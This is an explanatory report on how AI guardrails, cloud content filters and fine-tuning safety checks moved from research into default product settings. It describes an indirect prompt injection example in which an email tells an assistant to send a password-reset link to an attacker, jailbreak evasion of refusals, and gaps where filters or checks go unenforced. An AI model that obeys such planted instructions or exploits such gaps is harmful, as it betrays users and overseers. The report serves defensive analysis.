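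Following several policies at once is hard. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* counts an answer as correct only if the model gets the label right for every policy. The larger version did this 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for the tool OpenAI uses internally. These scores understate how accurate the models are on individual policies. With five policies, a model that got each label right 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Still, the tool OpenAI released was somewhat weaker than its internal one.

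### Libraries that run the checks

A guardrail library supplies the code around the classifier. NeMo Guardrails, Guardrails AI and Meta's LlamaFirewall are well-known examples. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI agent for a refund, and the shop built the agent with LangChain, a popular framework for such software. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* sets out what NeMo Guardrails does:

1. It checks the customer's message before the model receives it.
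2. The model responds with a request to use a tool, such as looking up the order, and the library checks this response.
3. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the library runs its input checks again before the next model call.
4. The loop ends when the model gives an answer that requests no more tools.

An agent that calls the model five times therefore goes through ten rounds of checks. The repetition is useful because the order notes, which the agent retrieves only after the customer's first message, could contain a malicious instruction.

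The checks can be classifiers or simple rules. LlamaFirewall relies on PromptGuard 2, a small model that labels text but can't generate it, according to *OpenGuardrails* (2025). NeMo Guardrails can use Llama Guard, which moderated content much better than the library's own "self-check" method, as NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration* reports. Rules are faster and cheaper, but cruder. A sample filter in LangChain's *Guardrails* blocks messages that contain words such as "hack" or "exploit", so it would also block a harmless request for a hack to peel garlic. It checks only the first message of a conversation, so a user could ask about hacking a database in the second. LangChain offers the filter as an illustration, but it shows how much work a developer still has to do after choosing a library.

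### From release to installation

New guardrails have come out every year since 2023. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced Meta's classifier, Google released ShieldGemma in 2024, and IBM's Granite Guardian was available by December 2024. Many papers build on these tools, including *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026). LlamaFirewall was available by October 2025, when *OpenGuardrails* introduced both a classifier and a platform for running it. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) dates gpt-oss-safeguard to 29 October. ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the release, describes the model as a core part of OpenAI's safety systems, so in this case use in a product came before publication.

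Anyone could download these tools on the day of release, but developers still had to connect them to their own models. NVIDIA's *Content Safety with Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* instructs developers to start a second server for the safety model, confirm that it is running, and write a configuration file that connects it to the main model. The safety model also needs its own memory. The fips-agents tutorial *Configure Safety Shields* calls for a second graphics chip with at least 48 gigabytes of memory to run Llama Guard, which could double the hardware for a small project. Some classifiers are smaller, including a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, but vLLM's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* still has developers serve every size as a separate model.

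### Defaults in the common serving tools

The easiest way to protect people using applications whose developers never think about guardrails would be to build a guardrail into the software that runs the models. Three widely used programs for running models are vLLM, Ollama and Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference*. LangChain works one level up, in the application. The table describes their documentation, including vLLM's *Security* guide, as of particular dates in 2026.

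| Tool | Documentation and date | Guardrail without a decision by the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Settings for the server's front end, 26 May | None listed; the list of add-ons that process requests is empty by default |
| vLLM | Security guide, 10 September | None described; the guide covers networks, access keys, tools and plugins |
| Ollama | Pages on authentication and on compatibility with OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, 1 May | None described |
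| Hugging Face's server | Overview and feature list, 26 August | None listed |
| LangChain | Guardrails page, 23 November | No; the developer has to add the built-in checks |
| LangChain | Agents page, 30 November | None listed among the defaults of its ready-made agent |

The evidence on Ollama is the thinnest because those pages cover only part of the program, but other tools' instructions also suggest that its guardrails are optional. Llama Guard 3 is a separate model that Ollama users have to run themselves. Redpanda's *ollama_moderation* component, which checks Ollama's answers, has no default model, so the developer has to name one. Hugging Face has put its own server into maintenance mode and recommends vLLM, among others, which makes vLLM's defaults more important.

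vLLM does have some protective defaults. It rejects media downloads larger than 256 megabytes, limits audio to ten minutes, and ignores plugins that add new web routes unless the operator names them. These settings keep strangers from crashing or taking over the operator's server. Harmful answers mostly hurt other people, and vLLM leaves those to the operator.

LangChain similarly makes guardrails optional. Its ready-made agent for long coding and research tasks comes with file storage, summarisation, helper agents and prompt caching, which all help the agent finish its work, but no guardrails. LangChain supplies two that developers can add, a filter for personal data and a step that asks a person to approve risky actions. The filter checks only the user's messages unless the developer also turns it on for the model's answers and tool results.

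### How many developers use guardrails?

There is no good count of how many applications run an open-source guardrail, and download figures can't replace one. The closest studies are about how companies control AI more generally.

Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven of the companies used AI only as an assistant for jobs such as writing and explaining code. Four gave agents limited tasks of their own and had people verify the results. One of these four, in a safety-regulated field, required two people to review code. Two companies experimenting with more ambitious agents used guardrails along with other measures, but these only partly solved their problems. The study didn't count guardrail users, and its recruitment favoured people who already knew a lot about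 AI.

This fits Wang and colleagues' view that companies trust human approval more than automatic checks. Human approval works for code because someone can read it before it goes into the product. A public chatbot answers too many questions for people to review each answer, so it has to rely on the model's training and whatever filters the developer installed.

People who recommend safeguards don't always use them. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who defend organisations against cyberattacks, nearly all participants suggested having models look up documents to reduce made-up answers, but only one did this. Some proposed fine-tuning for the same purpose, but nobody had done it. Participants who recommended keeping models on the company's own machines were using commercial cloud models. These measures aren't guardrails in the narrow sense, but the findings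 are a good reason not to assume that people who favour guardrails use them, especially developers who know less about security than these participants.

### False alarms and delay

Guardrails also wrongly flag harmless requests, which annoys paying customers. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared several guardrails on AI agents that control robots. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of harmless tasks when it ran at the perception stage, before the agent had made a plan, and 18.39% at the planning stage. The agent completed 61.87% of harmless tasks without a guardrail and 59.20% with Llama Guard in its least disruptive position.

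Most of the guardrails slowed the agent down, and the slowest made it take about 20 times as long. Llama Guard at the planning stage cut the time to 91% of normal, probably because blocking a task ends it early, so a shorter time does not always mean a better guardrail.

False alarms can be just as common with ordinary text as in the unusual case of robots. *Exstill* (2026) tested guardrails on 72,229 items from 21 public benchmarks in six languages. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless content. *Exstill* comes from the makers of a competing guardrail, which flagged 9.8%. Everyday traffic would probably set off fewer alarms, because benchmarks often include harmless questions that look suspicious.

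When few requests are harmful, even a modest false-alarm rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100,000 daily requests are harmful. A guardrail that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of the others would block 90 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would still leave about 11 harmless requests blocked for every harmful one. A developer who reviews the blocked requests could easily decide that the guardrail is broken.

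The delay for each check can be small. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an average of about 22 milliseconds for its own small classifier, on a test of only 607 items. Ten such checks would add about a fifth of a second to the refund request. A classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict takes longer. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) notes that guardrails based on language models can also take up memory and reduce the number of requests a system can handle.

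### Should a guardrail be on by default?

One argument for leaving guardrails to developers is that their products differ. A bank may want its chatbot to refuse to recommend shares, while a crime writer needs an assistant that will discuss murder. *OpenGuardrails* offers configurable policies because definitions of unsafe content vary across benchmarks and classifiers. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kuamr, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared five commercial and open-source guardrails, including Guardrails AI, and found that stronger security often made a system less useful. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues work for a company that sells one of the five, but the false-alarm figures from other tests support the general point. A single strict filter in vLLM would suit few of its users, and many would turn it off.

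The opposing view is that developers rarely turn on optional safety tools. Nobody has measured how rarely, so this is still partly a guess. It is plausible because adding a guardrail takes time, uses memory and can draw complaints, and it often benefits someone other than the developer. The developers whose users most need protection are also likely to be those who have never thought about misuse.

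Because products differ, it makes sense to let developers change a guardrail, but that is a weak reason to leave it out by default. A serving tool could come with a small classifier that blocks only a few kinds of content and that developers could adjust or switch off. This would help people who use products made by careless developers, though it wouldn't stop anyone who runs a model to cause harm.

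The burden on users and maintainers is probably the harder problem. Everyone who installed the serving tool would have to download a second model and find memory for it, and the maintainers would get the complaints about false alarms. Some companies are trying to make the optional route easier instead. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard in March. These save developers from writing rules for teenagers from scratch, but only if they have already decided to run a classifier.

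### The five milestones

Classifiers and libraries need separate starting dates. Open-source guardrails reach the product and library milestones more easily than training methods do, because the published tool is already a model or a library.

| Milestone | Classifiers: lag from Llama Guard, December 2023 | Libraries: lag from the NeMo Guardrails paper, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | 0 months | 0 months |
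| First product | About 0 months, counting Llama Guard itself; no clear date for its first use in a consumer app | No clear date for a consumer app |
| Library | About 0 months, since software for running Llama models could also run Llama Guard | About 0 months, since the tool is a library |
| Cloud | No clear date; Azure and Amazon offer filters of their own | No clear date |
| Default | More than 35 months: not among LangChain's listed defaults on 30 November 2026 | More than 37 months, on the same evidence |

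## Cloud content filters: on by default or left to the customer

A cloud provider runs the model for its customers, so it can filter every request without asking them to install anything. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all built such filters but chose different defaults. Since February 2023, Microsoft has blocked hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm by default on Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. Amazon has offered similar filters on Bedrock, its model service, since November 2023, but customers have to set them up. Google filtered Gemini's output by default in mid-2024, then turned the filters off for new models that September.

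### What Azure blocks

Azure's filters rate each prompt and answer as safe, low, medium or high in severity for each of the four kinds of harm, and by default block anything rated medium or above. Microsoft defines hate as low severity when a research paper quotes a slur, medium when the text mocks or dehumanises a group, and high when it calls for violence against the group. A request for instructions for attacking someone counts as medium-severity violence, so the filters block it and the developer's program gets an error that names the category.

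The default settings also check prompts for jailbreaks and answers for copied song lyrics, articles and public code. They cover every Azure OpenAI model except Whisper, which transcribes speech. Customers can change all of these settings. Microsoft trained and tested the text filters for the four harms in eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others.

Azure also hosts models from other companies. In August 2025, Microsoft said its default protections covered all models in Azure AI Foundry, its wider catalogue, except Whisper. Its current list of defaults covers only Azure OpenAI, so it is unclear whether every model added since then gets the same filters.

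### How Azure's filters became defaults

In December 2022 Microsoft turned off Azure OpenAI's harm filters by default, promising to restore them early the next year. It told customers who wanted them in the meantime to contact support. The service became generally available in January 2023, and according to Microsoft's change log, filtering was on by default in February. It therefore seems to have opened to general customers with the filters off by default.

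Jailbreak detection took longer to become a default. Microsoft introduced it in preview on 15 November 2023 (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). It checks the prompt for signs of an attack, such as role-play or encoded text, instead of waiting for a harmful answer. At first, customers had to turn it on. In July 2024 Microsoft included it in a new default policy, DefaultV2, two months before declaring jailbreak detection generally available.

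DefaultV2 applied only to new deployments, which avoided breaking software that already worked. An application that a company had set up in June 2024 kept its old settings, so jailbreak detection stayed off unless someone turned it on.

Amazon automatically updates the models behind its filters, so customers who already use a filter get the improved version, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for a Gemini model it has already released, so customers have to move to a newer model to get a better filter.

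Microsoft also gave customers more ways to loosen the filters. From November 2023, any customer could choose to block only high-severity content, although turning the filters off completely still required Microsoft's approval. A faster mode, which shows users text before the filter has finished checking it, also needed approval at first but was open to all customers by May 2024.

### From prompt injection to Prompt Shields

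The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, while in an indirect prompt injection it is someone else, who hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user. In Microsoft's example, Bob uses an AI assistant to summarise his email. Eve sends him a long message that ends with instructions to find a password-reset link in his inbox and send it to her website. The assistant's software pastes her message into the model's prompt, and the model may treat her instructions as if they came from the developer.

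Researchers had publicly described this kind of attack by February 2023. Microsoft announced a preview of its response, Prompt Shields, thirteen months later, on 28 March 2024 (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*). Prompt Shields combined the existing jailbreak detector with a new one for indirect attacks. Both became generally available in September 2024.

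At the same time, Microsoft released Spotlighting, a set of prompt-writing techniques developed by its own research and security staff to help a model recognise outside text. The simplest technique puts special markers before and after a document. Another, datamarking, repeats a marker throughout the document so that every part of it is labelled. Microsoft reported that datamarking was significantly better at preventing indirect attacks. Developers have to build these techniques into their own prompts.

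Azure's current list of defaults includes the jailbreak detector but not the one for indirect attacks. One likely reason is that the second detector needs the developer to identify which text came from outside. A request to forward all important emails to a certain address is normal if the user types it but an attack if it appears in an email from someone else. According to Microsoft's documentation in 2025, this detector required an OpenAI model and specially formatted documents. Microsoft can't format an application's documents itself if it can't tell them apart from the rest of the prompt. Leaving this detector off by default is a serious gap for AI agents, which often read emails and web pages written by strangers.

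### Amazon left the choice to customers

Amazon launched its filters as a service for customers to configure. AWS's *Safeguard generative AI applications with Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2023), published on 28 November, gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice. The bank can forbid that topic and choose how strictly to filter hate, insults, sexual content and violence. Amazon made the service generally available on 23 April 2024. By then the service also filtered criminal activity and prompt attacks, according to AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock is generally available* (2024).

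Normally, a Bedrock guardrail does nothing until a developer names it in a request to the model. Bedrock then checks the prompt against all the chosen rules at once. If the prompt breaks one, the user sees a message the customer wrote in advance, and the customer pays only for the check. Otherwise the model answers, and Bedrock checks the answer before returning it.

Amazon charges for these checks on top of the price of the model. If it turned guardrails on for everyone under its current pricing, customers' bills would rise and some of their requests would fail. Both are good commercial reasons to leave the decision to customers, whose needs may also differ. But a developer who never thinks about misuse gets only the protection built into the model.

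In March 2025 Amazon gave companies a way to require every team to use the same guardrail (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). The company writes an access rule that names a guardrail, and Bedrock rejects any request that doesn't use it, so a developer who forgot the guardrail would get an error.

### How one administrator can set a default for a company

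Since April 2026, administrators have been able to apply a guardrail without any work by developers. Companies often divide their work among many AWS accounts and control them from one management account. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), dated 3 April, describes how that account can now impose a guardrail on all the others. A setup guide from the preview, AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), gives the main steps:

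1. The administrator creates a guardrail in the management account, once for each region where it should apply.
2. They save a numbered version, which other accounts can't change.
3. They give the other accounts permission to use it.
4. They write a policy that names this version, and attach it to the whole company, a department or a single account.

Bedrock then applies the guardrail to requests from those accounts, even if the developer doesn't know it exists. If a team has its own guardrail, Bedrock runs both and the stricter rule applies. Administrators can exempt particular models.

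Developers inside the company can't turn this off, which makes it stronger than a default. Guardrails are still optional for Amazon's customers, since an administrator has to decide to use them, but one security team can now make a decision that previously depended on hundreds of developers.

Administrators can also set up the safeguards incorrectly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* warns that an incorrect guardrail identifier leaves the safeguards unenforced and stops the accounts from using Bedrock's models. Developers can also tag parts of a prompt for checking, which could let the rest through unchecked. The preview guide told administrators to ignore these tags, but its sample policy applied them, so anyone who copied the sample would have let developers exempt parts of a prompt from checking.

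Amazon has since added similar controls for agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes checks at the gateway between an agent and other systems. These checks run outside the agent's code, so they apply no matter how much freedom the agent has. Customers still have to write the policy that turns them on.

### Google turned its filters off

According to Google's documentation from July 2024, the Gemini API blocked content with a medium or high probability of being harmful unless the developer changed the setting. On 24 September, Google released new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash without this default, leaving developers to decide which settings suited them best (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*). Google's *Safety settings* lists the adjustable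 filters, including one for jailbreaks, as off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections that developers can't disable, which cover severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The optional filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexual content, other dangerous content and jailbreaks.

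Google justifies the change by citing "the model's inherent safety". This is reasonable for ordinary use, because an extra filter may mainly add false alarms if the model already refuses most harmful requests. The argument is less convincing for jailbreaks, which are designed to get around those refusals. In Anthropic's tests, constitutional classifiers stopped most of the jailbreak prompts that got past Claude's safety training. Google's filters are different and may help less, but the result shows that a second layer can add a lot of protection against jailbreaks.

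The providers' settings are also hard to compare because "medium" means different things. On Azure it describes how severe the content is, while on the Gemini API it describes how likely the content is to be harmful. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability score than "The robot slashed me up", even though the second sentence describes something worse. Google Cloud's version of the filters can use both probability and severity scores.

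Google Cloud has a separate service, Model Armor, that screens for prompt injection, jailbreaks, harmful content and sensitive data. In July 2025, Google's *Model Armor release notes* announced a preview of "a default security configuration" for new prediction endpoints, the addresses applications use to reach a model. In September, Google announced that Model Armor was integrated by default with Gemini Enterprise, its AI product for workplaces.

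These defaults may protect less than they seem to. Google's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes protection for Gemini requests as something customers configure for a project or for individual requests. According to Google's *Configure floor settings*, customers who set it for a project can choose to block violations or only log them, so a company could have Model Armor running and still let every attack through. Administrators can set minimum requirements for a whole organisation's Model Armor templates, but Google enforces the project-wide checks on actual prompts and answers only one project at a time, while Amazon's guardrail can be enforced across a whole company.

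### What a default does to 1,000 applications

To illustrate how much these choices could matter, suppose a provider introduces a new filter for a cloud model used by 1,000 applications, 600 of which are older than the filter. Suppose also that 50 companies own 20 applications each, and that 10% of developers change whichever setting they start with.

| How the provider offers the filter | Applications with the filter on |
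|---|---|
| On by default for every application | 900 |
| On by default for new applications only | 420 |
| Off by default, but 10 companies impose it on all their applications | 280 |
| Off by default | 100 |

If the filter is on by default only for new applications, developers keep it on in 360 of the 400 newer applications and turn it on in 60 of the 600 older ones. If 10 companies require the filter in their 200 applications, developers turn it on voluntarily in 80 of the other 800. Coverage varies by a factor of nine across the rows, even though developers behave the same way in each.

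The size of the effect depends on how often people change settings. If a share *a* of developers turn off a filter that starts on, and a share *b* turn on a filter that starts off, then

difference in coverage = 1 − a − b

With both shares at 10%, the difference is 80 percentage points. With both at 40%, it is only 20.

The 10% is an assumption, and the true rate probably differs between filters. Developers are more likely to turn off a filter that annoys their customers, and less likely to if they must apply for permission. Developers who turn on an optional filter may run the riskiest applications, such as public chatbots. In that case, covering 100 applications would prevent more than a tenth of the harm that covering all 1,000 would.

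### Amazon's 88%

A filter's mistakes also affect more customers when it is on by default, so its accuracy matters more. In March 2025, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), Amazon claimed that its guardrails help customers block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content (text and images). It repeated the figure when it launched company-wide enforcement in April 2026. The figure is a best case, and the April announcement describes neither the test nor how often the guardrails block harmless content.

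Even a single guardrail's false-alarm rate can vary widely, as Llama Guard's did in the independent tests on robots. Amazon's figure is better read as a marketing claim than as an estimate of the protection a customer will get.

### The five milestones

Cloud content filters have no single founding paper, because companies were filtering online text automatically long before chatbots. The table therefore measures time from each filter's first preview. It leaves out Azure's harm filters, which seem to have existed before Microsoft turned them off in December 2022, and Google's adjustable filters, which went from on to off.

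| Milestone | Azure's jailbreak detection | Azure's detection of indirect attacks | Bedrock Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | No single founding paper | No single founding paper; researchers had described the attack by February 2023, 13 months before the preview | No single founding paper |
| First product and cloud, in preview | November 2023: 0 months | March 2024: 0 months | November 2023: 0 months |
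| Cloud, general availability | September 2024: 10 months | September 2024: 6 months | April 2024: 5 months |
| Library | Not applicable, since Microsoft runs the filter | Not applicable | Not applicable, since Amazon runs the filter |
| Default | July 2024, for new deployments: 8 months | Not among the listed defaults: more than 32 months | Not a default for customers in general: more than 36 months; administrators could impose it company-wide after 29 months |

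## Safety checks on hosted fine-tuning

Research published in 2023 showed that customers who fine-tune a model can weaken its safety training, sometimes without meaning to. A content filter checks only the model's inputs and outputs once it is in use. A company that sells fine-tuning can also screen the customer's data before training begins and test the finished model before anyone uses it. OpenAI and Microsoft do both. OpenAI was screening data by August 2023, about two months before the research appeared, and Microsoft introduced both checks for GPT-4 on Azure in May 2024. OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service, which will also end its checks.

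### One training job, two sets of checks

Suppose a travel company wants a chatbot that writes like its staff, and it has 2,000 old customer conversations to train on, some of them with rude customers.

Before training starts, Azure automatically checks the conversations for the same four kinds of harm as its content filters, such as violence and hate. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails and Azure tells the company which categories it found. After training, Azure simulates conversations with the new model, using the approach Microsoft uses to test the original models, and measures how often the answers are harmful. If the rate is too high, Azure blocks deployment and again lists the categories. The company can revise its data and try again, and it doesn't pay for the failed run.

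Customers can't change these thresholds, according to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. A company that has set its Azure content filters to block only the most severe material still faces the standard checks when it fine-tunes. Microsoft also says it doesn't store the training data for these evaluations and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable.

OpenAI's process is similar. The company screens the data when the customer starts a job, and a file that has passed can be reused without another wait, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories. Some resemble Azure's four, and the others include harassment, propaganda, sensitive data and advice on committing illegal acts. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many examples fail in any category. Customers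 can pause a reinforcement fine-tuning job to try out the partly trained model, but that version must also pass a safety screening.

A customer's log from early 2026, posted in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, shows how long safety checks can take. Training a version of GPT-4.1 mini took 47 minutes. OpenAI's system then began evaluating the model against its usage policies. Eleven minutes later, a test called "refusals_v3" hit an internal error and restarted. It restarted again after another 30 minutes, and then the whole job failed. The log records no policy violation. OpenAI's system withholds a model when a test breaks, which is safer but leaves the customer without the model they trained.

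### Which came first, the research or the checks?

OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo on 22 August 2023 (The Decoder, 2023). In its announcement, OpenAI said that it screened training data with its Moderation API, which labels harmful text, and a second moderation system powered by GPT-4, to preserve the model's safety features. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) came out in October, so the lag for data screening is about −2 months.

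OpenAI had evidently foreseen the problem but hadn't solved it. According to a summary by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, the researchers weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through the same public service. They also found that harmless, commonly used datasets could weaken it somewhat. Screening is of little use in that case because the data contains nothing harmful.

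Testing the finished model can catch damage regardless of its cause. Azure's test is the earliest with a firm date. *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (Frame, 2024) introduced the test and Azure's data screening on 21 May 2024, seven months after the paper. GPT-4 fine-tuning entered public preview the same day, after six months of private trials.

OpenAI's own test is harder to date. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (20 August 2024) says that the company continuously ran automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models, so the lag for some kind of testing was at most ten months. But the announcement doesn't mention 13 categories or say that a failing model would be blocked. No entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* between October 2024 and August 2026 announces the start of the blocking system with 13 categories either. The name "refusals_v3"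 suggests at least two earlier versions, so OpenAI may have tightened the test gradually without telling customers.

Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the 2023 research. Frame writes that customers worried about accidentally removing a model's protections, and that Microsoft also wanted to stop people from adapting powerful models for malicious purposes. The customers' worry probably helped the checks arrive quickly. A travel company doesn't want its chatbot to insult people, so checking the finished model protects the company as well as the public.

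The launch of a new product was also a convenient time for Microsoft to add the checks, because nobody had public software running on fine-tuned GPT-4 that the checks could break. Older models may have had less protection. Azure had offered fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 since October 2023, but as of November 2025, Microsoft's page on the checks listed only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

That page also still described the checks as a preview, 18 months after they began. Microsoft had made GPT-4o fine-tuning generally available long before then, advertising "built in safety guardrails for fine-tuned models". The preview label matters less than usual because the checks run automatically.

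### What the checks can miss

A test of a finished model covers only certain kinds of harm and a small sample of possible conversations. A model can pass and still behave badly on a subject the test leaves out, or after the customer connects it to tools and documents absent from the test. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations. It also said in 2024 that it monitored how customers used their fine-tuned models, which could reveal problems that pre-deployment tests missed.

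A single pass or fail is less informative about a model than it appears, because the result also depends on how the test is run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined several choices that researchers make when they measure the safety of fine-tuned models, including temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. All of the choices affected the measurements, often substantially, and the size of the effect varied with the original model, the training data and the amount of training. The paper also found it useful to combine refusal counts with other measures of harmful content.

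Chance can change the result of a safety test. Suppose a test asks 100 questions in a category and blocks any model that gives more than five harmful answers. A model that answers harmfully 4% of the time should pass, but it would fail about 21% of the time. A model that answers harmfully 8% of the time should fail, but it would pass about 18% of the time. Asking more questions would reduce both errors but would make the test longer and more expensive.

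Adding categories helps to catch more kinds of harm, but it also creates more opportunities for a false alarm. If an acceptable model has a chance *f* of failing each category by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, then

chance of a false block = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of categories. With *f* at 2%, a test with four categories would wrongly block about 8% of acceptable models, and one with 13 would block about 23%. These rates are invented, and neither OpenAI's guides nor Microsoft's page gives real ones.

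### False alarms

Customers of both companies have complained about false alarms. Their posts show how a mistaken block affects customers and how hard it can be to fix. They don't show how common the problem is, because people whose fine-tuning jobs succeed have no reason to post, and outsiders can't inspect the data.

An academic reported in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that OpenAI had rejected data for training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. The data contained some crude language, but the same task had been possible with GPT-3.5. Deleting the offending posts would have prevented a comparison between the two models. The academic then tried a public benchmark of political tweets, which OpenAI's system also rejected.

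The error message didn't identify the offending lines. Another customer ran 900 examples through the Moderation API and removed the 17 it flagged, but OpenAI still rejected the remaining data. This is probably because OpenAI also screens the data with a second system, mentioned in its 2023 launch announcement, that customers can't run themselves.

Azure customers have had the same trouble. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described data that Azure rejected for violence even though OpenAI's moderation tool hadn't flagged it. The two companies' checks evidently differ, so a file that passes one may fail the other.

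Screening can also hinder safety work. To train a model to recognise abuse, a developer needs examples of abuse, and one forum user said that OpenAI's filter made such fine-tuning "effectively impossible". Another warned that a file can be rejected for containing harmful requests followed by refusals, which a developer might use to make a model safer. Human review of exceptions would help, but one customer who wrote to two OpenAI teams had heard nothing after a month.

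Blocks on finished models are more expensive because they come after training. In *This fine-tuned model was blocked*, a customer had trained GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble, then used the same examples with DPO, adding a rejected answer to each. The data passed the initial screening, but OpenAI blocked the finished model. The block could have been a false alarm, or it could have been correct if the second round of training made the model less safe in a way that nobody could have spotted in the data.

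The clearest evidence of an error comes from *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. A customer fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis, and the model failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, using the same settings and random seed, and the new model failed too. A forum reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

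The same reply appears in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where customers had reported that the test was crashing. One customer asked for a release note explaining what had gone wrong, but the person who had announced the fix had no further information. Another was still getting the error afterwards. Customers could not tell whether OpenAI had changed its test or the test had malfunctioned, so a company planning a product launch around a fine-tuned model would have had to plan for either possibility.

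Providers also differ in who pays when a check blocks a model by mistake. Azure doesn't charge for a run that fails its checks. OpenAI doesn't bill reinforcement fine-tuning customers for time spent on safety evaluations, but it does bill them for the training. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer complained of spending $500 on a model that OpenAI then blocked for harassment, although the training data was for a specialised programming language. The customer had put up with earlier false alarms because those jobs cost only about $5. Charging for blocked models gives customers another reason to resent the checks, and perhaps to look for a service without them.

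### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never used fine-tuning. On 2 July, it extended this to organisations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, as long as the model they want to train is still available.

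Finished models keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027, so a model fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 on the last possible day would work for about a week.

OpenAI told developers in an email that fewer of them needed fine-tuning. It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). A customer discussing the email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether OpenAI also wanted to save money.

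The closure will end OpenAI's checks on customers' new training jobs, but its effect on safety depends on what those customers do next. Some will take OpenAI's advice and write better prompts for a standard model. They won't need the checks, because prompting leaves the model's safety training unchanged. Others will fine-tune elsewhere. Google and Amazon still offer managed fine-tuning, as Sawers notes, and customers who move there will get whatever checks those services run. A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on its own machines has no provider to check the result.

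Suppose 1,000 companies fine-tune on a service that checks every model. When the service closes, 700 switch to prompting, 150 move to another service with similar checks, and 150 train open-weight models themselves. The share of fine-tuning that gets checked falls from 100% to 50%, and 150 companies now have models that nobody else tests. But the number of companies altering a model's safety training also falls, from 1,000 to 300, so the total harm could rise or fall.

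The companies that keep training models may also be the ones best able to do without a managed service. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools, told Sawers that a small group of firms are training models more than ever, with their own machine-learning teams and computing clusters, while everyone else has moved on to improving the software around the model. If that is right, hosted checks will cover a shrinking share of serious fine-tuning even where the services stay open.

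Azure's checks will outlast OpenAI's for some of the same models. In February 2026, davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Microsoft would let current customers keep training both models, and said that hundreds of customers used fine-tuned versions. This is one of the few public indications of how many organisations such checks reach, though it counts users of the models rather than training jobs.

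By January 2027, OpenAI's data screening will have been in place for a little over 40 months. Its end date is worth recording along with its start date, as with Google's RLHF service for PaLM.

### The five milestones

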